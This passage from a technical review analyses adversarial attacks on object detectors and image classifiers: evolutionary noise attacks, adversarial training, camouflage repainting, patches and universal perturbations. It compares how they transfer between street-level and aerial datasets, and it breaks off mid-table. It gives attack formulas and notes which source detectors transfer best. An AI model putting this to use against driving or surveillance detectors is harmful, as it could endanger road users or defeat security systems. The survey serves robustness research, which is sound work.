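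For the driving images, Chan and Cheng trained a new RetinaNet on Waymo data to a mean recall of 95% and attacked it on 30 random frames. The paper shows several attacked frames and describes the attack as successful. It doesn't report the average number of changed pixels, the average L2 norm or the number of easy images, the three figures that revealed the difference between the detectors. Even if all 30 attacks succeeded, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

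The missing comparison between COCO and Waymo would probably have been informative. When Chan and Cheng repeated runs on the same image, the noise and the number of generations each had a standard deviation below 15% of the mean. A twofold difference between the datasets would have stood out from that variation, although images also differ from one another and 30 is a small sample. The comparison would not have shown whether the photographs or the retrained detector caused the difference.

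The journal abstract covers more than the conference paper. It lists YOLOv5 alongside RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, and describes applying the attack to benchmark datasets for "autonomous terrestrial and aerial vehicles". The aerial images probably come from VisDrone, since the reference list includes the 2021 VisDrone detection challenge. The abstract gives no success rate or noise level for these images, so it indicates that EvoAttack has been tried on them but not how well it worked compared with street scenes.

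### The pixel schedule on small boxes

The schedule is a reason to expect a difference on aerial images. Chan and Cheng chose α and β through repeated runs on COCO, where boxes are often large. They illustrate the formula with α = 15, β = 750, P = 0.01 and a box of 160 by 200 pixels. The same values give very different results on smaller boxes.

LINZ, a set of aerial photographs of New Zealand at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, provides a realistic example of a small object. According to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), a car in LINZ measures about 40 by 16 pixels. The labels mark only its centre, so the researchers drew a square box of about 42 by 42 pixels around each car. The table also includes the 20 by 20 pixel car from the earlier examples. It shows the number of pixels changed per object in a single generation and their share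 of the box.

| Generation | 160 × 200 box | 42 × 42 box | 20 × 20 box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 (0.003%) | 1 (0.06%) | 1 (0.25%) |
| 300 | 20 (0.06%) | 20 (1.1%) | 20 (5%) |
| 750 | 50 (0.16%) | 50 (2.8%) | 50 (12.5%) |
| 751 | 320 (1%) | 18 (1%) | 4 (1%) |
| 2,000 | 853 (2.7%) | 47 (2.7%) | 11 (2.7%) |

These numbers are inferred from the published formula, and the experiments may have used different values of α and β. But two conclusions hold for any similar values.

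Early in the schedule, at generation 300, the attack changes 80 times as large a share of the 20-pixel car as of the large one. The changes also accumulate, and adding up g/15 over 300 generations gives about 3,000 pixel changes per object. If selection preserved them all, they would affect fewer than a tenth of the pixels in the large box but would be enough to alter every pixel in the small box seven times. Selection will discard many of them, and the algorithm stops mutating an object once the detector no longer detects it. Still, the attack could easily put more noise on a small object than is needed to hide it, because its smallest steps are too coarse.

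The later change of phase, at β, is meant to raise the pixel count. It does so for the large box, from 50 to 320, but for the small one the count falls from 50 to 4. The count falls for any box under 5,000 pixels (about 71 by 71). For boxes under 1,875 pixels (about 43 by 43), it does not return to 50 before the search stops at generation 2,000. The LINZ cars and most of the objects in VisDrone are below this smaller size.

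It is hard to say how much this affects the attack's success. A detector may lose most small objects long before generation 750, in which case the second phase would matter little. But EvoAttack has to hide every object in the image, and a drone image with 50 cars is more likely to contain one that is still detected at that point. The search would then slow down when it was supposed to speed up. Setting n as a share of the box from the start would remove the problem. So would tuning α and β again on drone images, but then the attack would need adjusting for each dataset, and calling it "data-agnostic" would be harder to defend.

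### A rival search that wins on one dataset and loses on the other

McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues provide the figures that the Waymo experiment lacks, though from very few images. Their attack, TM-EVO, is a modified EvoAttack that tries to reduce the noise while it searches. Its fitness score has three parts:

F = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + w₃M₃,

where M₁ is the average confidence over the original objects, M₂ the changed pixels as a share of the pixels inside the boxes, and M₃ the L2 norm divided by the distance from the original image to an all-black or all-white one, whichever is farther. The weights start at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so at first the search cares mostly about keeping the noise low. Whenever ten generations pass without progress, it raises w₁ by 5% and lowers the other two by 5%, which lets it accept more noise in return for lower confidence. It also tries undoing a random selection of earlier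 changes, and leaves them undone if the detector's confidence stays the same.

The team ran both attacks on five COCO and five KITTI images, against Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer-based detector. With five repeats, each attack had 100 runs. All of them succeeded, so the results cannot show a difference between the datasets. Success was also easier to achieve than in the 2022 paper, because an object counted as hidden once its confidence fell to 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the setting for the size of each pixel change was 0.4, at least eight times higher.

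The noise and the run time did vary. On average, TM-EVO changed 60.8% fewer pixels than EvoAttack, but its other advantages came and went:

| Detector | Images | TM-EVO's L2 norm against EvoAttack's | TM-EVO's run time against EvoAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | COCO | almost identical | similar |
| DETR | KITTI | 10.2% worse | similar |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 30.9% better, averaged over COCO and KITTI | 111.9 seconds faster |
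| Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 30.9% better, averaged over COCO and KITTI | 112.4 seconds slower |

The two run-time differences for Faster R-CNN almost cancel, so the paper correctly reports that the overall average run time is the same for both attacks. However, a user who attacks only driving images would see a difference. The overall average can't show that run time is independent of the dataset, because it hides the differences between datasets.

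With only five images per dataset, though, one unusual KITTI image could account for the whole reversal. The team tested statistical significance only for the difference in changed pixels, not for the L2 norm or run time. It is therefore safer to treat the ranking of the two attacks on those measures as unsettled on both datasets than to conclude that KITTI favours EvoAttack.

### Retraining the detector for each dataset

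Choi and Tian (2022) made a much larger comparison in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*. They trained the one-stage detector YOLOv4 once on KITTI and once on COCO traffic, a subset of COCO with eight classes such as car, person and stop sign. They split KITTI's labelled images evenly between training and testing. COCO traffic has 71,536 training images and 3,028 test images.

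YOLOv4's training loss is the sum of three parts, for objectness, box location and class. Choi and Tian made white-box attacks from each part separately and from the sum. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, here ten, and after each one pulls the image back to within ε of the original. The table gives the results for ε = 8, the largest noise level tested. The relative falls are calculated from clean mAP scores of 80.10 on KITTI and 66.10 on COCO traffic.

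| Attack | Fall on KITTI | Relative fall | Fall on COCO traffic | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, objectness | 55.83 points | 70% | 47.08 points | 71% |
| FGSM, objectness | 27.31 points | 34% | 12.45 points | 19% |
| PGD, location | 10.66 points | 13% | 3.24 points | 5% |
| PGD, class | 9.59 points | 12% | 3.58 points | 5% |

The strongest attack, the ten-step objectness attack, does almost the same relative damage on both datasets. The gap of nearly nine points in the first row comes from the higher clean score on KITTI. But the one-step version of the attack does almost twice as much relative damage on KITTI as on the other dataset, and the location and class attacks do more than twice as much. Testing with only the ten-step attack would therefore have made the two datasets look equally vulnerable.

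The objectness attack is the most damaging on both datasets, so that part of the ranking carries over. Its lead over the location and class attacks is similar in mAP points, at 45.17 on KITTI and 43.50 on COCO traffic, though the abstract presents these differences as percentages. The ratio is less stable. The objectness attack lowers mAP about 5 times as much as the next most damaging single-loss attack on KITTI and 13 times as much on COCO traffic. Many of the errors it caused were false boxes, so the fall in mAP does not measure how many cars the detector missed.

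The ranking of the defences changes more clearly between datasets. Choi and Tian retrained the detector on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, and varied which part of the loss they used to generate those attacks. They then tested each version against the ten-step objectness attack at ε = 4.

| Source of the attacks used in training | mAP on KITTI | mAP on COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
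| None (ordinary training) | 28.43 | 22.17 |
| Location only | 37.86 | 33.23 |
| Class only | 39.29 | 31.71 |
| Objectness only | 49.43 | 33.30 |
| Sum of all three | 39.65 | 34.58 |
| Whichever of the three does most harm to each image | 42.26 | 34.77 |

Training on objectness attacks alone has a large advantage on KITTI, where it is best by 7 points, but none on COCO traffic, where it comes third behind the two methods that use all three parts. The gaps on COCO traffic are small, with the best method leading the second by 0.19 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs that would show whether such a gap is noise, so the ranking there is less certain than the lead on KITTI.

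Choi and Tian suggest that conflicting gradients may be the reason. Attacks on the class loss and the location loss push the pixels in different directions, so training against one can weaken the detector against the other. Attacks on the objectness loss fall between the two and overlap with both. If the conflict is worse on KITTI, the best training there would use only attacks on the objectness loss. Their evidence for the conflict is a two-dimensional plot of attacks on one KITTI image, which they call typical. They did not measure the conflict on COCO traffic, and they present the explanation only as a possibility. The COCO traffic set also has 19 times as many training images as KITTI and more than twice as many classes, and either difference might change which defence works best.

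### Keeping the detector fixed

In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) took eight detectors already trained on COCO and, without retraining them, attacked them first on COCO images and then on PASCAL VOC images. Five of the detectors were sizes of YOLOv8, from nano (n) to extra-large (x). Because the detectors stayed the same, any difference in the results should come from the photographs or from how the team ran the attack.

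Like EvoAttack, their method changes only pixels inside the boxes that the detector currently reports, but it is white-box and follows the gradient. At each step,

x′_new = x′ + λ · (∂L/∂x′) · M,

where M is a mask made from the boxes and λ the step size. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, whereas this attack moves the pixels with larger gradients further. It stops when nothing is left to detect or when it reaches a preset success rate or a preset distortion, which the team defines as one minus the correlation between the clean and attacked images.

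Against the detector used to make the noise, the attack brought mAP below 1 on both datasets for all eight models. The difference appeared when the team showed the attacked images to other detectors. Noise made with YOLOv8x caused an average relative fall of 86.6% on COCO and 99% on VOC, according to the paper. The first average includes YOLOv8x itself. Over the seven other detectors, the published scores give 85% on COCO and still 99% on VOC. (The paper's figure of 73.61% for the Swin Transformer on VOC is a misprint carried over from COCO, since a drop from 53.35 to 0.67 is 98.7%.)

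The other results make it doubtful that attacks transfer better between detectors on simple photographs, though this result could suggest that they do, since VOC has fewer and larger objects per image.

| Noise made with | Tested on | mAP on COCO | Relative fall | mAP on VOC | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | Faster R-CNN | 27.90 → 5.32 | 81% | 46.13 → 0.41 | 99% |
| YOLOv8n | YOLOv8x | 40.02 → 29.52 | 26% | 64.00 → 1.25 | 98% |
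| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8x | 40.02 → 13.96 | 65% | 64.00 → 19.75 | 69% |
| Swin Transformer | YOLOv8x | 40.02 → 14.50 | 64% | 64.00 → 18.18 | 72% |

Noise from the smallest YOLOv8 lowers the largest one's scores only slightly on COCO but drastically on VOC. Noise from Faster R-CNN or the Swin Transformer is only slightly more effective on VOC than on COCO. It is more likely that the YOLO noise was stronger on VOC, perhaps through more steps or a looser limit on distortion, than that VOC photographs are easier to attack, because easier photographs should produce a similar change in all the rows. This is the best-controlled of the re-runs on ground-level images, but the paper doesn't report the distortion behind the two sets of scores, so the comparison can't separate an easier dataset from a stronger attack.

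The team generated new noise from the VOC images instead of reusing the noise from COCO. However, the paper's discussion describes the experiment as if the COCO noise had remained effective on VOC.

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the attack by Pham and colleagues needed 90 steps to fool a detector on an image with separate objects and about 580 on an image where one object's box lay inside another's. They give only one image of each kind, but they list overlapping boxes as a weakness of the method, and overlaps are common in crowded scenes such as full car parks.

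### Most re-runs stay on the ground

Many attack papers test on only one dataset. *Corrupting Attention* (2026), for example, cuts the mAP of DETR from 42.1 to 0.97 and tests eight transformer-based detectors, all on the 5,000 validation images of COCO. This is partly because re-running an attack on another dataset requires a detector that works on the new images, and most ready-made detectors are trained on COCO. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large robustness benchmark, looked for detectors trained on PASCAL VOC and found only two.

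Papers that do use several datasets tend to choose ones of the same kind. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests a patch attack on seven detectors with both COCO and INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs. Its headline results are an mAP of 0.40% on COCO, for a patch trained on a tiny version of YOLOv3, and 6.95% on INRIA, for a patch trained on YOLOv9. Because the two patches were trained on different detectors, they can't be used to tell which dataset is harder.

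An attack's lead can vary even between similar driving datasets. *MotionPatch* (2026) optimises a patch for walking and running pedestrians and compares it with earlier patches on three driving datasets and three detectors. On Waymo, the patch's success rate is 10 to 18 points higher than the baseline's, depending on the detector. On Argoverse 2, which also shows streets recorded from self-driving cars, it is the best attack in most comparisons but not all.

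### One camouflage attack from the ground and from above

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent example of rerunning an attack across viewpoints. The attack repaints the whole vehicle rather than adding noise or a patch. An image generator gives the vehicle the colours and textures of its surroundings, or of something typical of the scene such as grass or water, while keeping its shape. The team trains the generator to make the detector classify the result as background.

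They tested the same two detector designs, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based ViTDet, on 400 COCO images containing vehicles and 728 aerial images from LINZ. They followed the same procedure on both datasets but trained a separate generator for each, chose different scene types and reference textures, and sampled the surroundings of each vehicle with a filter of 75 pixels on COCO and 11 on LINZ.

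The aerial images are also unusual. Fang and colleagues cut LINZ into crops of 112 by 112 pixels, each covering only 14 metres of ground, and enlarged them to 512 by 512. This enlarges a car of 40 by 16 pixels to about 183 by 73, comparable to a nearby car in a street photograph, and each crop has room for only a few cars. The detectors scored 98% on the clean crops, far higher than detectors score on whole drone images. Because the experiment changes the viewpoint but leaves out small objects and crowding, it is a poor guide to VisDrone but a fairly clean test of whether looking straight down matters.

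The choice of dataset mattered little for the new attack. The table shows the relative fall in average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, calculated from the published scores. For attacks that use both ways of choosing a texture, the figure is the average of the two. The other six attacks are earlier ones that the team ran for comparison.

| Attack | Type | Faster R-CNN, LINZ | Faster R-CNN, COCO | ViTDet, LINZ | ViTDet, COCO |
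|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | repainting | 77% | 82% | 87% | 83% |
| Diff-PGD | repainting | 29% | 27% | 38% | 25% |
| AdvCAM | repainting | 9% | 23% | 16% | 24% |
| TOG | noise | 15% | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| NAP | patch | 9% | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| BadPatch | patch | 2% | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| DiffAttack | noise | 0.3% | 9% | 0.3% | 9% |

The new attack does slightly better on COCO against one detector and on LINZ against the other, so viewpoint has no consistent effect on it. TOG is also stable across the two datasets, but much less effective. The other attacks' results depend on the dataset. AdvCAM is nearly as good as Diff-PGD on COCO but far behind it on LINZ, and DiffAttack has some effect on COCO but practically none on LINZ. Against Faster R-CNN, AdvCAM is more effective than TOG on COCO but less effective on LINZ.

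Some of these differences may reflect how much each attack altered the vehicle. The team measured this with structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. AdvCAM was far more successful on COCO, where it made larger changes (scores of 0.65 to 0.68) than on LINZ (about 0.96). It might have done better on LINZ if allowed to alter the vehicles as much there. The new attack was similarly successful on the two datasets, but it also made larger changes on COCO, with scores of 0.84 to 0.85, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 on LINZ.

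Fang and colleagues report that copying a car's immediate surroundings gives less coherent camouflage in ground-level photographs, because the pixels next to the car may belong to a distant building or the sky. In images taken from above, they nearly always belong to the ground beside it. This affects how well the car blends in for a human observer more than whether the detector finds it. Against Faster R-CNN on COCO, copying the surroundings was slightly more effective than the scene-wide texture, leaving an average precision of 15.0% rather than 16.6%. Against ViTDet it was less effective, leaving 19.2% rather than 12.5%.

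The datasets also differ in how well a camouflage made for one detector fools another. On COCO, images made to fool ViTDet left Faster R-CNN with an average precision of 38.5%, against 15.8% for images made to fool Faster R-CNN itself, which is the usual pattern. On LINZ the order reversed, with 11.4% for the images made for ViTDet and 22.9% for those made for Faster R-CNN. An attacker who did not know which of the two detectors was in use would do better to train on ViTDet for the aerial crops, but would have little reason to prefer either for the COCO photographs.

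## Reusing a perturbation made on one dataset against another

Fang and colleagues trained a new generator for each dataset, so their attack could adjust to the differences in the aerial crops. A finished perturbation reused on another dataset keeps the pattern that worked before, even if the new images contain smaller objects or the new detector relies on other features.

When a perturbation is reused, the images can change, the detector's training data can change, or both can. Three papers kept the images and switched to a detector with different training data: *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017), *An Empirical Study on Cross-Data Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors* (Staff, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), and *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models* (Manasut, Ibtasham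 and colleagues, 2025). *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) kept the detector's training data and moved finished patches to new photographs. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) tried new photographs both with and without a change in the detector's training data.

| Images under attack | Detector with the same training data | Detector with other training data |
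|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | The ordinary success rate, where every study starts | Xie and colleagues; Staff and colleagues; Manasut and colleagues |
| Another dataset | Bayer and colleagues; Wu and colleagues (COCO patches on VOC and INRIA) | Wu and colleagues (COCO patches on INRIA, detectors trained on VOC) |

### A detector trained on other data

The attack by Xie and colleagues, called DAG, works on the candidate boxes inside Faster R-CNN. For every candidate t that matches an object, it picks a wrong class at random and then changes the pixels to reduce

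L = Σ [f_right(x, t) − f_wrong(x, t)],

where f is the detector's score for a class. Candidates that the detector already misclassifies drop out of the sum, and the search stops when none are left or after 150 steps. A perturbed image can lead the detector to propose new boxes, so the team attacked about 3,000 candidates per image instead of the usual 300.

They generated this noise on the VOC 2007 test images, then ran the perturbed images through a second detector with the same network design but different training data. The table gives results for ZFNet, the smaller of their two network designs. The relative drops are calculated from the published scores.

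| Detector used to make the noise | Detector under attack | Shared training images | mAP | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | VOC 2007 and 2012 | yes | 61.07 → 22.15 | 64% |
| VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 validation set | none | 56.03 → 25.40 | 55% |
| VOC 2007 and 2012 | VOC 2007 | yes | 58.70 → 13.14 | 78% |
| VOC 2012 validation set | VOC 2007 | none | 58.70 → 30.41 | 48% |

Against the detector that produced it, the noise lowered mAP by 94% to 97%, so some of the effect disappears whenever the training data change. More of it disappears when the two detectors have no training images in common. The larger combined set contains all of VOC 2007, which makes the 64% and 78% in the table poor evidence of transfer to a detector with unfamiliar data. The other two rows are better evidence, and there the noise still removed about half of the score. (The last row also involves a source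 detector with less training data, which might account for part of the drop from 78% to 48%.)

The noise was very faint, with an RMS change of less than 0.5 out of 255, under a tenth of that of the TOG noise that Chow and colleagues measured. The damage came from the noise's structure, since the same noise with its rows and columns shuffled barely changed mAP.

VOC 2007 and VOC 2012 hardly differ in the ways that matter for drones. Both contain ordinary photographs with the same 20 classes, and the detectors probably also shared earlier training on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs.

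The network design mattered far more than the training data. Noise made on a ZFNet detector trained on VOC 2007 lowered the score of a VGG-16 detector trained on the same data by only 5%, from 69.14 to 66.01. Researchers who change both the dataset and the network can therefore attribute a failure to the dataset when the network caused it.

### How much shared training data matters

Staff and colleagues trained Darknet models, the networks behind early versions of YOLO, on datasets that overlapped to different degrees, and attacked them with TOG. According to summaries by both Manasut and colleagues and Bayer and colleagues, the attack carried over better the more training data two detectors shared. But datasets that share many images also tend to resemble each other in other ways, so we can't tell from this correlation whether the identical images or the general similarity is responsible.

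Manasut and colleagues ran a larger experiment on ships. They trained six YOLO models on every combination of three datasets with different object sizes, which gave 42 detectors. They then used every detector to attack every detector, 1,764 attacks in all, with the version of TOG that makes false objects appear. Merging all vessel types into one class prevented mismatched labels. For each attack, they used the source detector to compute fresh noise on the target's own validation images, with a limit of 8/255.

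The table shows the average relative fall in mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, for source detectors trained on one collection. (The paper's conclusion attaches the 5.7% to SMD-Plus, but its statistical tests show that the figure belongs to SeaShips.)

| Source detector's training data | All targets | Targets with no shared training data |
|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS (mostly small and medium objects) | 13.5% | 2.2% |
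| SeaShips (mostly large objects) | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| SMD-Plus (all sizes) | 9.1% | 7.4% |

The 13.5% in the first row may have more to do with easily attacked targets than with shared images, because removing the overlap also removes every target trained on ABOships-PLUS. Those detectors were the easiest to attack, which Manasut and colleagues attribute to the collection's small boxes and to ships that blend into the background. For the other two collections, the proportion of targets with ABOships-PLUS in their training data is similar with and without overlap (4 in 7 against 2 in 3), and the averages hardly change.

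On a fixed set of targets, training the source detector on more collections strengthened the attack only modestly. Perturbations made on detectors trained on all three collections, which share data with every target, lowered mAP by 11.2% on average, against 9.4% for detectors trained on one. Among pairs with no overlap, detectors trained on two collections had no significant advantage over those trained on one. This fits the idea that extra training data helps an attacker mainly by making an overlap with the target's data more likely.

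These drops are all much smaller than those in the VOC experiment, but the gap is weak evidence that ships are harder to attack than the objects in VOC. The averages mix six YOLO models, and DAG also became much weaker when the network changed. In addition, fabricated boxes affect mAP differently from wrong labels.

### Finished patches on new photographs

Patches are easier to reuse than noise, because attackers usually train one pattern on many images. Wu and colleagues listed "dataset agnostic" among the goals for their patch and defined it as fooling detectors trained on disparate datasets. They trained the patch on 10,000 COCO photographs containing people, pasting a rescaled copy over each person, and minimised

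L = Σ max(S_i + 1, 0)²,

averaged over images and random transformations. S_i is the raw score of the i-th candidate box, and a positive value means that the detector sees a person. Candidates already below −1 add nothing to the loss, so the patch does not waste effort on them.

The team tested the patches on VOC and INRIA photographs with two versions of Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, then on INRIA with versions trained on VOC. Average precision for people fell sharply in all three tests. Patches trained against several detectors at once were the most effective. The VOC-trained detectors were less robust on INRIA than the COCO-trained ones, so changing the training data made the attack easier. Evidently, a reused patch can work better against an unfamiliar detector if that detector is weaker to begin with.

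A separate test on VOC shows how much of the damage came from the pattern by comparing the patch trained on people with a plain grey one. The test covers all 20 classes, and the average precision for four of them is given here.

| VOC class | No patch | Grey patch | Patch trained on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 |
| Car | 86.5 | 19.6 | 10.7 |
| Bus | 82.9 | 26.9 | 13.5 |
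| Horse | 84.5 | 22.7 | 8.3 |

The pattern accounts for 30 of the 78 points lost on people but only 9 of the 76 lost on cars, where most of the loss came from covering the car. A patch trained on horses left a higher score for horses (27.9) than the grey patch did, so training on the right class did not guarantee that a pattern would beat plain grey.

Wu and colleagues also printed patches as posters and photographed people holding them at 15 locations. A poster trained on INRIA images instead of COCO had a high success rate against YOLOv2, the detector used to make it, but carried over less well to other detectors. The training images may therefore affect how well a patch carries over between detectors, although the comparison includes only one INRIA patch.

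Bayer and colleagues worked in the other direction, making patches on INRIA and testing them on COCO. They made 280 patches, ten with each of 28 recent detectors, and tested each set of ten on every detector. All the detectors had been trained on COCO, so only the photographs changed. Each patch was a square placed in the middle of the person, with sides three quarters the length of the bounding box's shorter side.

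The patches still worked on COCO. On both INRIA and COCO, larger models generally produced patches that carried over better to other detectors, while patches from the two smallest YOLOv8 models and from the YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR families carried over poorly. An attacker could therefore have used the INRIA results to choose a good source detector for COCO. The targets' vulnerability varied more between the datasets, with the YOLOv7 models much more sensitive on COCO than on INRIA.

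The patches generally lowered mAP by a larger share on COCO than on INRIA, the dataset they were made on. Patches of random noise also had a negligible effect on INRIA and a much larger one on COCO, so detectors must miss people in COCO more easily when something covers them. Bayer and colleagues attribute this to COCO's more complex images. The larger drop therefore does not mean that the patterns worked better on COCO. The detectors were also trained on COCO, so this tests the patches, but not the detectors, on unfamiliar images.

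*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports the opposite order, with attacks generally stronger on INRIA, and attributes this to the dataset's simpler backgrounds. The two papers used different patches and mostly different detectors, so their results don't establish which dataset is generally easier to attack. Complexity seems able to explain either result.

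### Universal noise on image classifiers

Researchers have tested reused noise more often on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, than on detectors. The results seem to conflict.

*Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) applied universal noise made with ImageNet photographs to images from Places-205, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. The classifier had the same or nearly the same design as before but was trained on Places-205. The share of images whose label changed was 19 to 30 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, depending on the design.

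Their own noise lost only 4 to 19 points. They made it without any images, by searching for a pattern δ that produces strong activity in every convolutional layer of the network:

Loss = −log(l̄₁ × l̄₂ × … × l̄_K),

where l̄_i is the average activity of layer i when the input is δ alone. The authors argue that noise trained on images becomes tied to those images, whereas this noise attacks the network's general-purpose filters. It did start from a low level, though. On ImageNet it changed 47% of labels for the VGG-16 network and 56% for GoogLeNet. A small loss from a modest starting point need not leave the attacker with a higher success rate.

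Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, tried to make noise for images of unknown size, with unknown labels. They trained it on several collections and found that it looked much the same whichever image they used. In one test, they cropped noise computed for an 84 by 84 pixel image and added it to 32 by 32 images from a different collection. It fooled the classifiers between 58% and 90% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 56% to 92% for noise computed for each small image.

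Most of this noise turned out to consist of one wave in each colour channel. The team therefore built a simpler attack from three sine waves:

x′ = x + ε · sign(sin(a·u + b·v + c)),

where u and v are a pixel's coordinates, and each channel has its own a, b and c. The whole attack has nine adjustable numbers and can fill an image of any size. With waves tuned only on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny general photographs, it fooled classifiers of bird species 50% to 95% of the time. Those classifiers were only 48% to 55% accurate, however, so even the birds they recognised may have been close calls. Against standard ImageNet classifiers, waves tuned on three collections succeeded 24% to 43% of the time.

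In a third approach, the attacker trains a generator, a network that produces noise for any image it receives, and reuses that network instead of a fixed pattern. Bayer and colleagues cite work by Naseer and colleagues in which a generator trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images fooled ImageNet classifiers.

In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) criticise the setup of several such experiments on targeted attacks, which try to make the classifier give one chosen wrong label. The generator's training images came from elsewhere, but the classifier that guided its training had already been trained on the target dataset, so the attacker had indirect access to data that was supposed to be unknown.

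They trained their own generator and two earlier ones on ImageNet, without that access, and tested them on other datasets. On some of these, targeted attacks barely transferred. On a collection of 200 bird species, an earlier method called CGNC produced the chosen label about 0.5% of the time, the same as guessing, and the new method did so 6% to 13% of the time. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the new method's rate was 9% to 13%, compared with 10% for guessing.

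| Attack | Attacker's data | Target classifiers | Limit per value (out of 255) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal noise, tested by Mopuri and Garg | ImageNet | Places-205 scenes | 10 | 19–30 points fewer labels changed than on ImageNet |
| Image-free noise, Mopuri and Garg | a trained ImageNet classifier, no images | Places-205 scenes | 10 | 4–19 points fewer labels changed than on ImageNet |
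| Sine waves, Qin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | bird species | 15 | 50–95% of labels changed |
| Sine waves, Qin and colleagues | three small-image collections | ImageNet | 15 | 24–43% of labels changed |
| Generator, Gonçalves and colleagues | ImageNet | bird species | 16 | 6–13% changed to the chosen label |

These results are compatible. The success rate of noise can fall by 20 or 30 points on new data while the noise still fools the model on many images. A pattern designed for unknown datasets should lose less than one fitted to a single dataset. Changing a label to anything else is also far easier than changing it to one of 200 chosen species. The noise limits also differ by up to 60%, and Qin and colleagues found that lowering theirs from 15 to 8 cut the sine waves' success on one dataset from 67–87% to 36–59%.

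### From classifiers to detectors

Qin and colleagues also added their sine waves, which they had tuned only on classifiers of small images, to COCO photographs. RetinaNet's average precision fell 47%, from 36.6 to 19.3. FGSM noise with the same strength limit lowered it by only 2.6 points, so strength alone does not explain the damage. But ordinary universal noise lowered the score to 22.5, so the sine waves' advantage, which was large on bird classifiers, was only about three points on a detector.

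*Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* reports a similar result for driving, in which universal noise trained against classifiers successfully attacked both one-stage and two-stage detectors. The noise was smaller than the driving images, so the attackers either enlarged it or laid copies of it side by side.

*Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) reports an older test in which images that fooled ImageNet classifiers had no visible effect on Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet. The paper's explanation is that a detector in effect crops each object before classifying it, and that cropping destroys the noise. This is doubtful for RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with no cropping step. A simpler possibility is that noise computed for one image and one classifier is too specialised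 to transfer, whereas universal noise has already had to work on many images. The paper also supports its result with an example picture rather than an average over a dataset.

Predicting a detector's behaviour from a classifier's is risky for several reasons. A classifier makes one decision per image, and an attack succeeds if it changes the label. A detector may have hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes over one object. As Wu and colleagues explain, if the attack suppresses only the best box, non-maximum suppression will select another, so a vanishing attack has to suppress them all. Objects in classification photographs also tend to be large and central. Noise that covers a whole drone image puts only a small fragment of its pattern on a 20-pixel car, and a universal pattern tuned on large objects may need to cover a larger area to work.

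Detection could be easier in one respect. The generators that Gonçalves and colleagues tested struggled because they had to target unseen classes. A vanishing attack tries to make the detector report no object, which is a possible output of every detector, whatever its classes.

### Between the street and the air

None of these studies makes a perturbation on street images and applies it to aerial ones, or the reverse. VOC, COCO and INRIA mostly show people from about eye level, and the ship collections come from cameras on boats or on the shore. Other researchers have tested patches made for one detector against another on VisDrone, but all of its images are aerial. Attacks on COCO-trained detectors in images taken from the air do not show what would happen with a detector trained on aerial data.

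The available results suggest that a perturbation would lose much of its effect on another dataset. When the detector was trained on a different set of VOC photographs, with the same network and test images, DAG reduced mAP by 55% instead of 94%. For a patch made on street scenes and used against a drone detector, the training data would be different, the camera would show the car's roof instead of its back, the car would cover far fewer pixels, and the network would probably be different too. Whole-image noise such as the sine waves does not depend on where the car is or which side is showing, so it might lose less of its effect. But the COCO test resized every photograph to 512 by 512 pixels before adding the waves, and shrinking a full-size drone image to that size would remove many of its small cars before the attack began.

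## Attack results by object size and camera distance

Researchers can roughly separate the effect of object size from the effects of viewpoint and training data by keeping the dataset and attack fixed and splitting the results by object size, number of objects or camera distance. Noise spread over the whole image lowers the detector's score by a larger percentage for small objects than for large ones, whereas patches usually do less damage as objects get smaller.

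### Small and large objects in COCO

Nguyen and colleagues attacked all 5,000 COCO validation images with EBAD, a black-box attack that generates noise using several substitute detectors at once and adjusts it based on the victim detector's outputs. The victim was RetinaNet, and no pixel value changed by more than 10/255. They then ran the attacked images through 23 detectors, including the substitutes, and split the results by object area, with small objects covering less than 32 by 32 pixels and large ones more than 96 by 96.

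The table gives the fall in mAP for eight of the detectors. The two substitutes were Faster R-CNN (with a ResNet-50 backbone) and YOLOv3. The larger group also included SSD and FCOS.

| Detector | Two substitutes: small | Two substitutes: large | Four substitutes: small | Four substitutes: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 27.2% | 13.5% | 33.0% | 20.9% |
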